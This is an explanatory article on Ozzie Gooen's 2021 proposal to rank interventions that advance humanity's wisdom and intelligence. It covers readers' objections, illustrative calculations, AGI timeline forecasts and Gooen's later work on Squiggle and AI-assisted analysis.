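# Ozzie Gooen's proposal for prioritization research on advancing wisdom and intelligence

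## What did Gooen propose in 2021?

On 18 October 2021, Ozzie Gooen published a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, "Prioritization Research for Advancing Wisdom and Intelligence". He proposed that researchers compare the many ways to try to make humanity wiser and more intelligent, from rationality courses to brain implants, to find out which most deserve money and work. Gooen is a researcher and software developer who leads the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit he founded in 2019 to study forecasting and epistemics (how well people, groups or systems form beliefs and judgments). The Forum's topic page *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* lists the post with 88 points, a score based on readers' votes, and 34 comments. Gooen also posted it on LessWrong, a forum devoted to rationality, with a note that the text suited the Effective Altruism Forum's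 audience slightly better.

The proposal grew out of Gooen's forecasting work. He had built Guesstimate, a spreadsheet in which every cell holds a probability distribution instead of a single number, and then Foretold, an application for collecting forecasts as full distributions. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), an account of that round's grants, quotes his successful application for $70,000 to build forecasting infrastructure. In it, he wrote that the main aim of forecasting in his movement would be to prioritize its actions better, and that he hoped eventually to set up evaluation procedures for many projects, including his own. A 2026 profile, the Foresight Institute's *Ozzie Gooen*, gives QURI's purpose as improving humanity's long-term future through better forecasting and epistemics. To estimate the value of a forecasting tool, though, Gooen first had to estimate the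 value of humanity reasoning better at all. He had been considering that question since at least January 2020, when he wrote a post, listed on his author page, *Ozzie Gooen*, on how to estimate the expected value of general intellectual progress. By 2021 it felt "a bit silly" to him that someone working on forecasting should have to answer it alone.

### The ideas the post takes for granted

Gooen wrote for the effective altruism (EA) movement, which uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Its members put a lot of effort into comparing problems before they pick one. *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, another Forum post, calls this habit by far the most valuable thing the movement has developed, then discusses how neglected such work had been. In *On Common Goods in Prioritization Research*, EdoArad (2020) used "prioritization research" to mean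 the collective effort to understand which actions do the most good in a given context, and counted even a personal choice of career as part of it. In practice, people usually compare how much good additional effort would do on each problem. The careers organization 80,000 Hours, in *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, looks for the areas where an extra year of work will have the greatest impact.

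A common tool for this is the ITN framework, short for importance, tractability and neglectedness. Effective Altruism Concepts' *importance neglectedness tractability* defines importance as how much better the world would be without the problem, tractability as how solvable the problem is, and neglectedness as how little attention it gets. To quantify the framework, people multiply importance (good done per percent of the problem solved), tractability (percent solved per percent increase in resources) and neglectedness (percent increase in resources per extra dollar). The units cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar.

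The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) serves a similar purpose in medicine. A year in full health counts as one and a year in poorer health as a fraction, so a health service can compare a hip operation with a course of antidepressants. The QALY took a long time to win acceptance, and the charity evaluator GiveWell met early skepticism. Gooen cited both as reasons not to give up on a comparison merely because it looks daunting at the start.

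Gooen aimed the proposal at longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, but allowed that similar research could make sense for people with other views. In a footnote, he wrote that he chose longtermists because they would probably have a "higher" discount rate than others, which would leave more room for slow interventions. Only a lower rate would do that, so "higher" seems to be a slip. A discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit loses weight for each year of delay. At 3%, a benefit 50 years away keeps about 23% of its weight; at 0.5%, it keeps about 78%.

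### The argument and its diagram

Gooen starts from the many ways to help humanity think better, which include rationality teaching, online education, forecasting systems, data platforms and, more radically, brain-computer interfaces. These methods have little in common, but many of their benefits overlap. In Gooen's example, ridding people of cognitive biases could improve their political decisions, and so could a forecasting system. When two interventions produce the same kind of benefit, it is natural to ask which produces more of it.

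Gooen thought the question was urgent because effective altruists were expanding their work on rationality, forecasting and institutional decision making while mostly ignoring brain-computer interfaces and fundamental improvements to the internet. He gave no funding figures for either group of fields. He worried that the movement would invest heavily in one field and realize ten years later that another would have been better.

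Any estimate of what a forecasting platform, a rationality course or a research tool is worth depends on what wiser decisions are worth. Gooen saw little sense in each field estimating that separately. One body of research could estimate the value of wisdom and intelligence as a whole, and every field could then use the result.

A diagram in the post shows the interventions leading to an intermediate node for wisdom and intelligence. Each intervention also has benefits that do not pass through the node, which Gooen called more idiosyncratic. Only the benefits that pass through the node are directly comparable. For example, his list includes antidepressants, and a ranking by wisdom and intelligence alone would count any gain in clear thinking but leave out relief from depression, the main reason people take them. Anyone using such a ranking to decide how to spend money would also have to account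 for the other benefits.

### Nineteen kinds of work

Gooen described his list as an early brainstorm. It has 19 intervention areas in four groups.

| Group | Intervention areas, with some of Gooen's examples |
|---|---|
| Human and organizational | Rationality research, marketing and community building (the Center for Applied Rationality, the blog Astral Codex Ten); institutional decision making; academic philosophy and cognitive science (the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford); research on cognitive bias (Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky); research management (what made Bell Labs work) |
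| Cultural and political | Freedom of speech and protection for journalists; liberalism (John Locke, Voltaire); epistemic security, meaning the protection of a society's ability to get and use reliable information; epistemic institutions |
| Software and quantitative | AI for research, short of artificial general intelligence (the nonprofit Ought); "tools for thought" such as note-taking software; forecasting platforms (Metaculus); data infrastructure and analysis (Faunalytics, IDinsight); fundamental improvements to the internet, and cryptocurrency; education innovations (open online courses, YouTube) |
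| Hardware and medical | Lifehacking and biomedical measures (nootropics, cleaner air, light therapy); genetic modification (cloning, embryo selection); brain-computer interfaces (Kernel, Neuralink); digital people, meaning minds that run as software |

The entries differ enormously in size. Liberalism is a political tradition several centuries old, while Metaculus, a website where users forecast events, had about 10,000 registered users when it applied to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019. An extra million dollars is a large sum for a website like that and close to nothing for liberalism, so it may be impossible to say which area is best until someone names a project within each.

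### Claims and open questions

Gooen condensed his position into five claims and asked skeptics to push back on any of them:

1. It makes sense, and is useful, to group these benefits under "wisdom and intelligence" or some close equivalent.
2. The interventions differ widely, but prioritization research can still compare them in an informative way.
3. Such research is challenging but probably tractable, and not dramatically harder than the same work in global health or existential risk.
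4. Little of it exists so far, especially in public.
5. The interventions are promising enough to justify significant work on ranking them.

A commenter quickly offered a counterexample to the fourth claim. They linked their own earlier post, which used an ITN-style comparison of rationality, democracy and evidence-based policy and ranked rationality highest. Gooen called the post extremely relevant.

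Gooen listed five open questions. The first was whether "wisdom and intelligence" is a workable idea to organize research around, and what might be better, though he had asserted a few lines earlier that the category is helpful. He also asked whether the research would meet unusual challenges or opportunities, and which directions it should take. The fourth question was how the research itself, as distinct from the interventions, would rank on the ITN framework. The last was how promising the best identifiable interventions are likely to be. He intended to write about some of these questions later and withheld his own answers to avoid anchoring his readers. No title on his author page, which runs to December 2025, indicates a sequel.

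### What counts as wisdom and intelligence?

In a footnote, Gooen defined "wisdom and intelligence" as "the overlapping benefits that would come from the listed interventions". He thought a full discussion would be too dry and technical for the post. He expected these benefits to be some combination of calibration, accuracy on key beliefs, the ability to do intellectual work efficiently and effectively, and knowledge about important things. A person is calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often things happen. For example, it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. Gooen added that the cluster is arguably a subset of "optimization power" or "productivity", that he was "really not sure about this", and that he hoped further research would find better terms.

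Read literally, the definition is circular, because the list contains things that advance wisdom and intelligence, and wisdom and intelligence is defined as whatever those things have in common. Changing the list therefore changes the concept. Gooen faced this problem when a commenter suspected that the rationalist community in the San Francisco Bay Area owes its quality to the people it attracts and hardly at all to its training or norms. Gooen replied that he had considered including recruiting as an intervention but left it out because it seemed more sensitive to the definition than other items. Recruiting able people makes a community wiser, but whether humanity gains depends on what those people would have done elsewhere.

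The four components give the idea more substance than the circular formula does, but a person or group can have one without another. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question, in a set where half the events happen, is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about them. A research group can work efficiently from false premises. The phrase "some combination" does not specify how much calibration is worth how much knowledge, and it would be hard to compare a forecasting platform with an online course without some view on that.

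None of the four concerns what people want, either. A commenter made this point by citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Very intelligent people have pursued completely different goals, so greater intelligence does not guarantee a better future, although the commenter also thought a more intelligent humanity might be better at limiting the harm such people do. Another reader recommended the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, for whom wisdom includes knowing when to apply rationality and how to combine it with emotion and intuition. That is probably closer to what most people mean by "wisdom" than calibration is.

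On LessWrong, a reader objected that wisdom and intelligence belong to individual humans, while some of the listed areas are clearly about groups. The reader wanted a different word for groups and suspected that improving group decisions might be a separate cause. Gooen answered that by "of humanity" he meant humanity as a whole, though he could see how the phrase might confuse people. He imagined a lot of overlap between the two kinds of work, and was open to several research projects but thought it too early to decide on a split. He did not explain how to tell whether a group has become wiser, which matters because a committee of well-calibrated people can still decide badly if its junior members keep quiet. He was aware of this gap, since he had named measuring group wisdom as a possible research direction.

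A commenter on the EA Forum argued that being well informed is distinct from being wise and intelligent, because a wise and intelligent person can still go wrong if the available information is scarce or slanted. Gooen had assumed that wisdom would include the useful parts of being well informed. He had considered the name "wisdom and intelligence and knowledge", but it "got to be a bit much". Since his footnote already includes knowledge about important things, the disagreement is mostly about the label. The commenter also argued that improving decision-makers' judgment and benevolence could be extremely valuable if a few of them will shape the long-run future, but that better means of coordination could matter more if the future depends on interactions among many competing parties.

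The most serious objection to the concept also concerned coordination. A commenter wrote that it is often clear what would serve the common good, and that society fails to do it because many individuals do not want to. Gooen agreed that wisdom and intelligence would not be very important if everyone knew what to do and simply refused, but he thought such cases highly unusual. Most big coordination problems he had seen involved a good deal of "confusion, deception, and stupidity".

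He offered no cases, and the two of them may have been thinking of different ones. For example, the owners in a fishing fleet may all know that the stock is collapsing but keep fishing because none gains by stopping alone. An enforceable quota would change that, but better forecasts would not. Gooen could reply that a society able to design and agree on a quota is wiser as a group, and his emphasis on humanity as a whole supports that reading. But the concept would then have to include bargaining and enforcement, which are not among his four components.

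### Disputes over what belongs on the list

One commenter wrote about genetic modification in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher that hides text from casual readers on forums. The commenter said that cloning and embryo selection seem to be literally eugenics. They thought many people would never work on this because of the associations, and that the damage might spread to every project or community connected with it. Gooen agreed that the category has substantial political problems but did not think they should affect the other areas. He assumed the easy position was to stay away from genetic modification entirely. He would set a very high bar and want a lot of new work before he felt secure enough to approach it. He was fairly confident that most of the other areas would be dramatically less controversial.

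In *Top 10 things that will advance wisdom and knowledge*, a hostile Reddit thread about the post, one anonymous reader named genetically modified babies as a stock rationalist answer, and others complained that ordinary schooling was missing. These readers already disliked the community, so the thread is weak evidence. Still, the complaint about schooling has some merit, because the list includes YouTube and online courses but never mentions schools.

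The commenter who had stressed recruiting also had doubts about quality. They found many of the items "very-online" and imagined how a new funding program might go. A grantmaker looking for AI projects ignores all of mainstream machine learning and funds an odd, obscure project. Ten months later, a post titled "Why I'm concerned about Giving Wisdom" appears on the Forum. The commenter did not really believe this story, but told it to show how money in fashionable fields can look to outsiders. The program's founders and early choices would therefore need careful attention.

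Gooen accepted that efforts to advance wisdom and intelligence could go wrong. He said he did not want to speed up machine learning at that point, even though people arguably build it out of a wish to accelerate wisdom and intelligence. But he also thought ignoring the area was risky, and he noted that badly done research on AI safety or biological risk can cause severe harm too. He favored trying, slowly and with extra deliberation. He also argued that the need for caution supported his proposal, since prioritization research is one way to find weak options before anyone funds them.

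Gooen wrote in the post that all of the areas could be viable candidates for substantial investment. In the comments, however, he said that he had made the list fairly comprehensive to encourage discussion and did not think every area deserved a lot of attention. Lifehacking, for example, did not particularly excite him as a use of serious EA funding. He also did not expect effective altruists to move into every field that ranked well, because he thought that in many of them it would be more practical to fund existing organizations. He guessed that prioritization could do more at the time to direct the movement's money than its people, because there was so much money to allocate.

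## Can such different interventions be compared, and is it worth the effort?

Almost two years before the proposal, Gooen had put a much narrower version of the problem to the Forum. Gooen (2020), in *How to estimate the EV of general intellectual progress*, asked how to value an intervention that costs $10 million and speeds up information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending data, by 1% per year for ten years. ("EV" is expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities.)

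One reader suggested estimating what the field produces in a normal year, and then how much more it would produce at the higher speed. On the simplest reading of "1% per year", ten years at 1% above normal speed add a tenth of a year's progress, so the $10 million is well spent if a normal year of information theory is worth more than $100 million. If the phrase instead means that the speed rises by another 1% every year, the gain is about 0.57 of a year and the threshold falls to roughly $18 million. Either way, someone has to put a dollar value on a year of information theory. The reader suspected that there is too little historical data to do this, since relatively few people made most of the intellectual progress of the last 300 years.

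Other readers also proposed methods, though nobody offered a numerical estimate. One suggested linking intellectual progress to innovation, and innovation to economic output, but admitted this was easier said than done. EdoArad found research on how professional evaluators judge the effects of science on society, but thought the existing measures leaned toward short-term results in health, security and technology. Gooen called this a useful step, though probably quite different from what people who judge actions purely by their consequences would want.

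### Faster progress can do harm

Two readers doubted that the number would be positive. One pointed out that a faster-growing field might draw researchers away from better work. The other worried that progress in some fields brings dangerous technology closer, or increases meat consumption and environmental damage through economic growth. Gooen agreed that such concerns arise whenever a field becomes better run, but he thought that, as a rule of thumb, improving how fields are run is a lot safer than making many of them less well run. He would have liked to apply intellectual abilities selectively, but where that is too hard, he thought improving them generally seemed "fairly good".

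The economist Matt Clancy, in *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, has since tested that rule of thumb on science as a whole. He assumes that a "time of perils" will begin when people can misuse new biological capabilities to kill on a large scale. An extra year of science improves health and income, but it also brings the perils a year closer. Delay has some value in the model because humanity might never have to go through the perils. Clancy based the size of the danger on a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records at predicting events) estimated catastrophic risks.

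If civilization is sure to survive, the benefits of faster science far outweigh the harms. The perils would have to raise annual mortality by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points to cancel the benefits, and the forecast increases were much smaller. If extinction is possible, the answer depends on whose forecasts one accepts and how much one values the future. By Clancy's estimate, the experts' forecasts of annual extinction risk were 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, anyone who accepts the experts' forecasts and values the future at more than 400 years of present welfare should not want faster science. On the superforecasters' forecasts, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that to justify the same conclusion.

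Clancy thinks faster science is very unlikely to be bad on balance. In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does as much good as giving a dollar each to 220 people who earn $50,000 a year. Some readers objected to the model's discount rate. Even at 1% a year, a benefit 1,000 years away keeps only about 0.005% of its weight, which makes extinction look far less bad than a longtermist thinks it is. Defenders replied that a discount rate is a practical way to allow for how little anyone knows about the distant future. Another reader asked why Clancy had left out AI, which forecasters in the same tournament considered more dangerous than engineered pathogens.

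In Gooen's favor, Clancy shows that a researcher can estimate the value of something as broad as science, using explicit assumptions that others can challenge. But for longtermists, Gooen's intended readers, even whether that value is positive or negative depends on whose forecasts they trust. Wisdom might be safer to increase than science, since a wiser society could also manage dangerous technology better, but Clancy's model does not cover this possibility.

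### The proposal as a formula

Gooen's 2021 post contains a diagram but no equation. As a reconstruction, the diagram amounts to this:

value of an intervention = (gain in wisdom and intelligence × value per unit of gain) + other benefits

The value per unit is the term that all the fields share, and the one Gooen wanted a common body of research to estimate. Suppose that, for the same money, a forecasting platform adds 3 units of wisdom and intelligence and a rationality course adds 2, and neither has other benefits. The platform is then the better choice as long as a unit has any positive value, so ranking the two doesn't require an estimate of that value. If more wisdom and intelligence did harm on balance, the order would reverse.

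The shared term starts to matter when the other benefits differ. Suppose a program supplying antidepressants adds 1 unit and relieves depression worth 10 points, while a rationality course adds 3 units and nothing else. If a unit is worth 4 points, the antidepressants are worth 14 points and the course 12. If a unit is worth 6 points, the course is worth 18 and the antidepressants 16. The two are equal at 5. With a good estimate of the shared term, funders could settle this comparison and many others like it. They could also judge whether either program beats a use of the money unrelated to wisdom, such as malaria nets.

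All of this assumes that wisdom and intelligence can be measured in a single unit. Gooen's definition has several components, and an intervention can improve one much more than another. For example, a forecasting platform might add 4 units of accuracy and 1 of research speed, while a research tool might add 1 unit of accuracy and 4 of research speed.

| Intervention | Accuracy | Research speed | Total if accuracy counts double | Total if speed counts double |
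|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting platform | 4 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Research tool | 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 |

Both interventions add 5 units in total, so the one that ranks higher is the one that adds more of whatever the researcher chose to weight more heavily. Measuring the interventions more precisely would not help, because the disagreement is about the weights.

The comparison still has some use. A third project that adds half a unit each of accuracy and speed is worse than the other two under any positive weights, so a researcher could reject it without deciding how to weigh accuracy against speed. Researchers could therefore probably identify bad options well before the best one. Gooen argued for the research partly on those grounds.

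The formula also treats a unit as equally valuable whoever gains it. But slightly improving a head of government's judgment may matter more than greatly improving that of a thousand students. If so, researchers need a separate value for each group, and using one shared estimate saves less work.

### How far does the analogy with GiveWell go?

Gooen conceded that there were no good ways to measure wisdom and intelligence. He still expected effective altruists and rationalists to cope, as others had with GiveWell and the QALY, because by 2021 these communities had done hundreds of person-years of prioritization work.

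The QALY is a good precedent because it solves the problem in the table above. Health economists combine conditions as different as pain, immobility and depression into one number. One way they do it is to ask people how many years of life they would give up to be free of a condition. The answers are rough, but the people answering can imagine the condition, and some of them have it. It is less clear who could judge how much improvement in calibration is worth an extra 10% of research speed, because the answer depends on what better calibration would do for the world decades from now, which nobody has experienced.

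One commenter on the proposal was more hopeful, and thought that factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few common causes behind many related scores, could measure intelligence even without an agreed definition. They also expected that once researchers had any measure of rationality, estimating its impact would be easier than predicting how many people a given program would persuade. Factor analysis can show which abilities tend to go together, but not which of them matter most for the future, so researchers would still need another way to weight them.

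GiveWell's history is less encouraging. It once had a broader remit, and according to *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, narrowing it to global health led to much better recommendations. GiveWell then planned in both 2018 and 2019 to widen its research again, but said it failed because too few staff could do the work and those who could had many other demands on their time. Its plan for 2020 covered only public health. The post adds that comparing very different interventions takes people who know ethics, economics, history and international relations, and that such people are hard to find. GiveWell's success is therefore good evidence that researchers can compare health charities, but much weaker evidence that they can compare embryo selection with note-taking software.

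Most of the other organizations Gooen cited as precedents also stay within one domain, among them Animal Charity Evaluators and Giving Green, which works on climate. His third claim was that prioritization research on wisdom and intelligence would not be dramatically harder than it is in global health or existential risk. The comparison with existential risk, where forecasters can differ by a factor of 140, is plausible, but the comparison with global health seems too optimistic.

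*The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* summarizes an argument for trying anyway. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the impact of different causes is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few do orders of magnitude more good than the rest. If one option is 100 times better than another, someone whose estimate is wrong by a factor of five in either direction will still usually pick the better one. Christiano also argued that people should at least try, because they would find out why the research is hard and could stop once further effort brought little.

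### Do projects differ more than areas?

A commenter on the 2021 post accepted most of Gooen's claims but noticed an unstated sixth claim, that whole areas differ enough in long-term impact for a ranking to be useful. The commenter suspected that individual projects vary much more than areas do. They also thought that areas are hard to evaluate separately, because they complement each other and tend to succeed together. They asked why one shouldn't invest in all of the areas and judge each project on its merits.

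Suppose area A has three projects worth 1, 4 and 25, and area B has three worth 0, 3 and 21. A is better on average, at 10 against 8. A funder who learns this and picks a project in A at random gains 2 points on average over a random pick in B. A funder who never compares the areas but can spot B's best project gets 21, more than twice A's average. With these numbers, judging projects well is much more useful than knowing which area is better. If B's projects were worth 0, 1 and 2 instead, even its best one would fall far below A's average, and knowing which area is better would matter more.

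Gooen expected some areas to be dramatically more exciting than others, though he agreed that funders would probably want to support several or all of them. It seemed "likely enough" to him that 70% of the funding should go to a single area, and that several others should each get less than 5% of the remainder. That would be under 1.5% of the total, whereas an equal split among 19 areas would give each about 5%. He did not name the top area or explain how he arrived at the figures. As a first step, he suggested surveying longtermists on how important and tractable they thought each area was.

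He also argued that if the areas turned out to be roughly equal, that would justify more prioritization research, because it would be a mistake to overlook any of them. Equal areas would mean more to search, but the search would have to be for good projects, and there would be little point in ranking the areas. The commenter's alternative is hard to put into practice, though, because few funders can judge both a brain-implant proposal and a philosophy institute. They have to decide which fields to learn about first, and that requires some view on how the areas compare.

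### Small grants instead of research

A reader on LessWrong proposed replacing most of the analysis with about 15 experimental grants of $5,000 to $15,000 each, or $75,000 to $225,000 in total. They argued that so little was known about these areas that funders would learn more from the grants than from a traditional cost-effectiveness analysis. The reader thought the best approach would probably combine the two, with the results of each round of grants informing the next analysis.

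Gooen replied that the plan already assumes some prioritization, since such experiments are possible in only a few of the areas. A small grant can pay for a rationality workshop, but not for a test of a brain implant or freedom of speech. He added that people had already run many experiments, often for much more than $15,000, and that no exciting new ones were obvious to him. He was open to more research on whether such grants were the best way forward, and the reader replied that they were open to more experiments on that question.

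Small grants also produce weak evidence. Suppose $10,000 pays to teach 40 people, and a researcher compares their scores on a reasoning test with those of 40 people who did not take the course. If scores typically vary by about 10 points from person to person, chance alone will often produce a gap of 2 points between the groups. A course that raises scores by 3 points would usually fail to show a statistically significant effect. Even a clear result would not show how much a point on the test is worth to the world. The grants could still show which teams deliver what they promise, and at $10,000 each, that may be enough reason to make a few.

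### Culture, politics and time

Even if researchers could rank the interventions well, the top-ranked work might not be worth funding. Gooen claims it would be, but one commenter gave three reasons for doubt. Changing a whole society's culture and habits is hard, and many powerful groups are already trying. People often see such attempts as a threatening political move and push back. And there may not be much time left before AI changes everything. The commenter still found the idea promising overall.

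Another reader replied that some of the interventions, such as the medical and hardware ones, do not depend on changing culture. Forecasting platforms and research tools mostly do not either. The first two reasons therefore count against rationality outreach and work on liberal values much more than against the rest of the list. It seems a ranking could account for this by marking down the areas that need public persuasion.

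The objection about time applies to the whole list. Gooen conceded that if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do what humans can in every area) were five years away, advancing wisdom and intelligence "probably isn't particularly useful". If AGI were 30 to 100 years away or more, the work would matter a lot, and he thought that even a less than 30% chance of such a long wait was considerable.

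Whether 30% is enough depends on what else the money could do. Suppose a slow program does 100 points of good if AGI takes at least 30 years and none if it comes sooner, while a faster project does 20 points either way. The slow program has the higher expected value, 30 points, if the chance of a long wait is 30%, but its expected value falls to 10 points if that chance is only 10%.

Work that began in 2021 had at least Gooen's five years, but forecasters in late 2026 disagree enormously about how much time is left. Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would sooner fire all its human researchers than give up its AIs. It put the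 chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The main reason for them was an estimate by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI.

Others are only a little more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, Google DeepMind's founder, expects AGI within two to three years.

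*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May, reports much longer forecasts. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their useful tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Together, the experts' figures imply about a 50% chance that AGI is at least 30 years away, well above the level Gooen considered worth acting on.

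There are good reasons to discount the longer forecasts. The panel answered months before METR's estimate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies overestimated it only slightly. The survey's definition is also so demanding that a world with superhuman AI researchers might not yet meet it.

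Even so, some forecasters with short median dates have allowed for a long wait. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) separately forecast, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the arrival of an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. Lifland's median was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Halstead gave the same chance that it would arrive after January 2050, and Kokotajlo after April 2030. All three have since shortened their forecasts. Those forecasts assumed development as fast as the technology allows, and an agreement to slow down would give wisdom and intelligence more time to have an effect.

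These dates affect some areas much more than others. A child born in 2027 after embryo selection will turn 20 in 2047, so genetic modification is a poor choice for anyone who believes the short forecasts. A forecasting platform or a research tool can help people within months. The comparison should therefore include how soon an intervention would help and the probability that AGI arrives first.

The research also takes time. A two-year study that began now would end in late 2028. Mowshowitz expects something close to a superhuman AI researcher to exist by then unless there is a slowdown, though he wouldn't be shocked if it didn't. He rejects both plans that need more time than the short forecasts allow and plans that fail if AI takes longer. Gooen's survey of longtermists could be finished in weeks and would be useful in either case. A program on the scale of GiveWell's makes sense only for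 someone who takes the longer forecasts seriously.

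## How did Gooen's own work develop after the proposal?

Gooen seems never to have published the answers he had promised to his open questions. His author page lists two posts from June 2026, about the cost of AI safety and the winding down of QURI. That month he also released a batch of old drafts and notes, organized and summarized with Anthropic's Claude. He described most of them as fairly old, the earliest from 2017, and did not mention a sequel. But he was still referring to the subject in February 2025, when he named "Advancing Wisdom and Intelligence" as one way QURI had thought about a group of topics that by then were mostly about AI.

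### Software before rankings

On 17 November 2021, a month after the proposal, Gooen published the first of an expected three posts on ambitious software for effective altruists. He thought the movement's main organizations were strong in philosophy but weak in technology. He compared their funders to early investors, who relied on intuition before specialists and data became common in finance. He imagined software that would cost $10 million to $100 million a year, or more. One of the 13 entries in his list of project ideas is "Anything that helps improve wisdom and intelligence". Another includes big lists of the estimated value of every AI safety paper, then every effective altruism paper, then every scientific paper.

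Gooen wrote the original document in March 2021, seven months before he proposed comparing the 19 intervention areas, so his preference for software did not come from such a comparison. He warned that his background had heavily biased the list. Two days later he posted about the opportunity costs of technical talent, which looks like the part on costs he had promised. No later title matches the third part, on how to get the projects started.

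One commenter doubted that a shortage of engineering was holding most of these projects back, because in their experience such projects usually fail for other reasons, such as not solving an important problem. Gooen agreed, but thought this applied mainly to getting a project started. The history of his own forecasting application, Foretold, partly supports the commenter's view. He had paid a contractor $30 an hour, about $50,000 in total, for roughly 70% of the code, and considered it a good deal. By 2026 Foretold had not worked for some time and QURI was closing it.

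In *ozziegooen's Shortform*, Gooen gave one reason for building tools instead of paying for research on priorities. He wrote that he would happily see $10 billion spent on working out what to do about AI safety, but that it is very hard to spend money on strategy. Better epistemic tools seemed to him a more concrete and achievable goal.

### Squiggle and relative values

QURI's main tool was Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with probability distributions. QURI opened it to early users in August 2022. For example, a Squiggle user might estimate that a research tool will save each person between 2 and 8 hours a year, and that between 50 and 200 people will use it. The user types "2 to 8" and "50 to 200", meaning that they are 90% sure each number lies in its range, and multiplies the two. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends by hand gives 100 to 1,600 hours. But if the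 two numbers are independent, they are unlikely to both be very low or both be very high, so the 90% range for the total is only about 150 to 1,070 hours.

In May 2023 Gooen proposed a format called relative value functions. A relative value function takes two items and returns a probability distribution for the value of the first divided by the value of the second. Ordinary estimates instead give each item's value in a fixed unit, such as dollars or QALYs.

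For example, suppose one rationality course improves the judgment of 200 people and another improves the judgment of 100 people by the same amount. This improvement is equally likely to be worth $1 or $100 per person, so the first course is worth $200 or $20,000, and the second $100 or $10,000. The first is worth exactly twice as much in either case, because the value per person is the same for both courses. However, someone who sees only these figures and treats them as independent will find four equally likely combinations. The second course is better in only one of them, $200 against $10,000, so they will conclude that the first has a 75% chance of being better and is worth, on average, about 51 times as much as the second.

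This format suits the 2021 proposal because all the interventions share one unknown, the value of wisdom and intelligence. That unknown cancels out only when two interventions produce the same kind of benefit, so the format doesn't help in weighing accuracy against research speed. Ratios are also hard to interpret when an intervention might do harm. A ratio of −5 can mean that the first item does good and the second does harm, or the reverse, and a denominator close to zero can make the ratio very large.

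Comparing all 19 areas with one another would take 171 judgments, although 18 comparisons against a single reference area would be enough if the judgments were consistent. QURI had larger lists in mind. Isabel's survey of its agenda, in *Estimating Everything Everywhere Always*, emphasizes Squiggle and the estimation of large utility functions, which assign values to a great many outcomes. Judging by their titles, none of Gooen's posts applies the method to his 19 areas.

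### The turn to language models

By June 2024 Gooen thought that large language models were becoming useful enough for QURI to reconsider its plans. In a brainstorm on the Forum, he described a process in which models would do most or all of an analysis. They would gather data, email questions to experts, build numerical models, make forecasts and present the results. He expected models to start with perhaps 10% of the labor and gradually take on more.

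Models were attractive partly because they are easier to study than people. Researchers can run the same model 500 times, change one thing and run it again. This might help with a problem Gooen had admitted in 2021, the lack of good ways to measure wisdom and intelligence. He also suggested using a fixed AI system to settle vague questions. For example, forecasters could predict whether a particular system will, on average over 20 runs, rate a project a failure. Averaging would make the result more stable but wouldn't remove any bias in the model.

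Gooen acknowledged that better forecasting could help authoritarian governments control people and companies exploit their customers. He thought developers could limit the harm by using their own tools to decide whether further improvements were worthwhile, and stopping if they weren't. This safeguard works only if the tools predict their own effects accurately and the developers accept an unwelcome answer, and even then a competitor might continue.

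He divided such a system into 13 components, from data collection to task orchestration, but did not try to rank them. He also wrote that he wasn't sure how to compare the cost-effectiveness of this work with other EA projects. Nearly three years after the proposal, he had described one of his areas in much more detail but still had not compared the areas with each other.

A commenter doubted that models could contribute much to complex decisions, where someone first has to think of the right option. They imagined a country that has refused to sign an agreement with the United States for two decades, and a forecast that gives a 10% chance of success within a year. Then a new ambassador meets every member of parliament and promises that the US will owe them a favor if they support the deal, and the country signs within a year. The forecast might have been reasonable, but it did not supply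 the idea that led to the agreement.

Gooen replied that models would struggle to beat some kinds of human invention for a while, but could automate a lot of more generic strategic work, such as some of what hedge fund researchers do. The commenter proposed a good test, which was to give forecasters options from both people and a model and see whose they rate more highly.

### AI intellectuals

Eight months later, Gooen made a stronger case in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (Gooen, 2025). He argued that people could build trustworthy systems for high-level strategic thinking with existing AI technology. People might use such a system to work out which companies should fire their chief executives, or how to divide resources among causes. The second task is close to the prioritization research he proposed in 2021, except that a machine would do it.

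The six beliefs he disputed were that such a system would be incredibly hard to build, that humans have some secret ingredient machines cannot copy, that the systems would be useless until they suddenly became revolutionary, that they would transform the world at once, that they are inherently dangerous, and that relying on them means losing control. He pointed out that the intellectuals his community trusted most worked mainly from public information, which a model can also read. He expected gradual progress, like that of self-driving cars. Even if transformative AI were five years away, he thought the systems might take three of those years to become good enough and gain institutions' trust.

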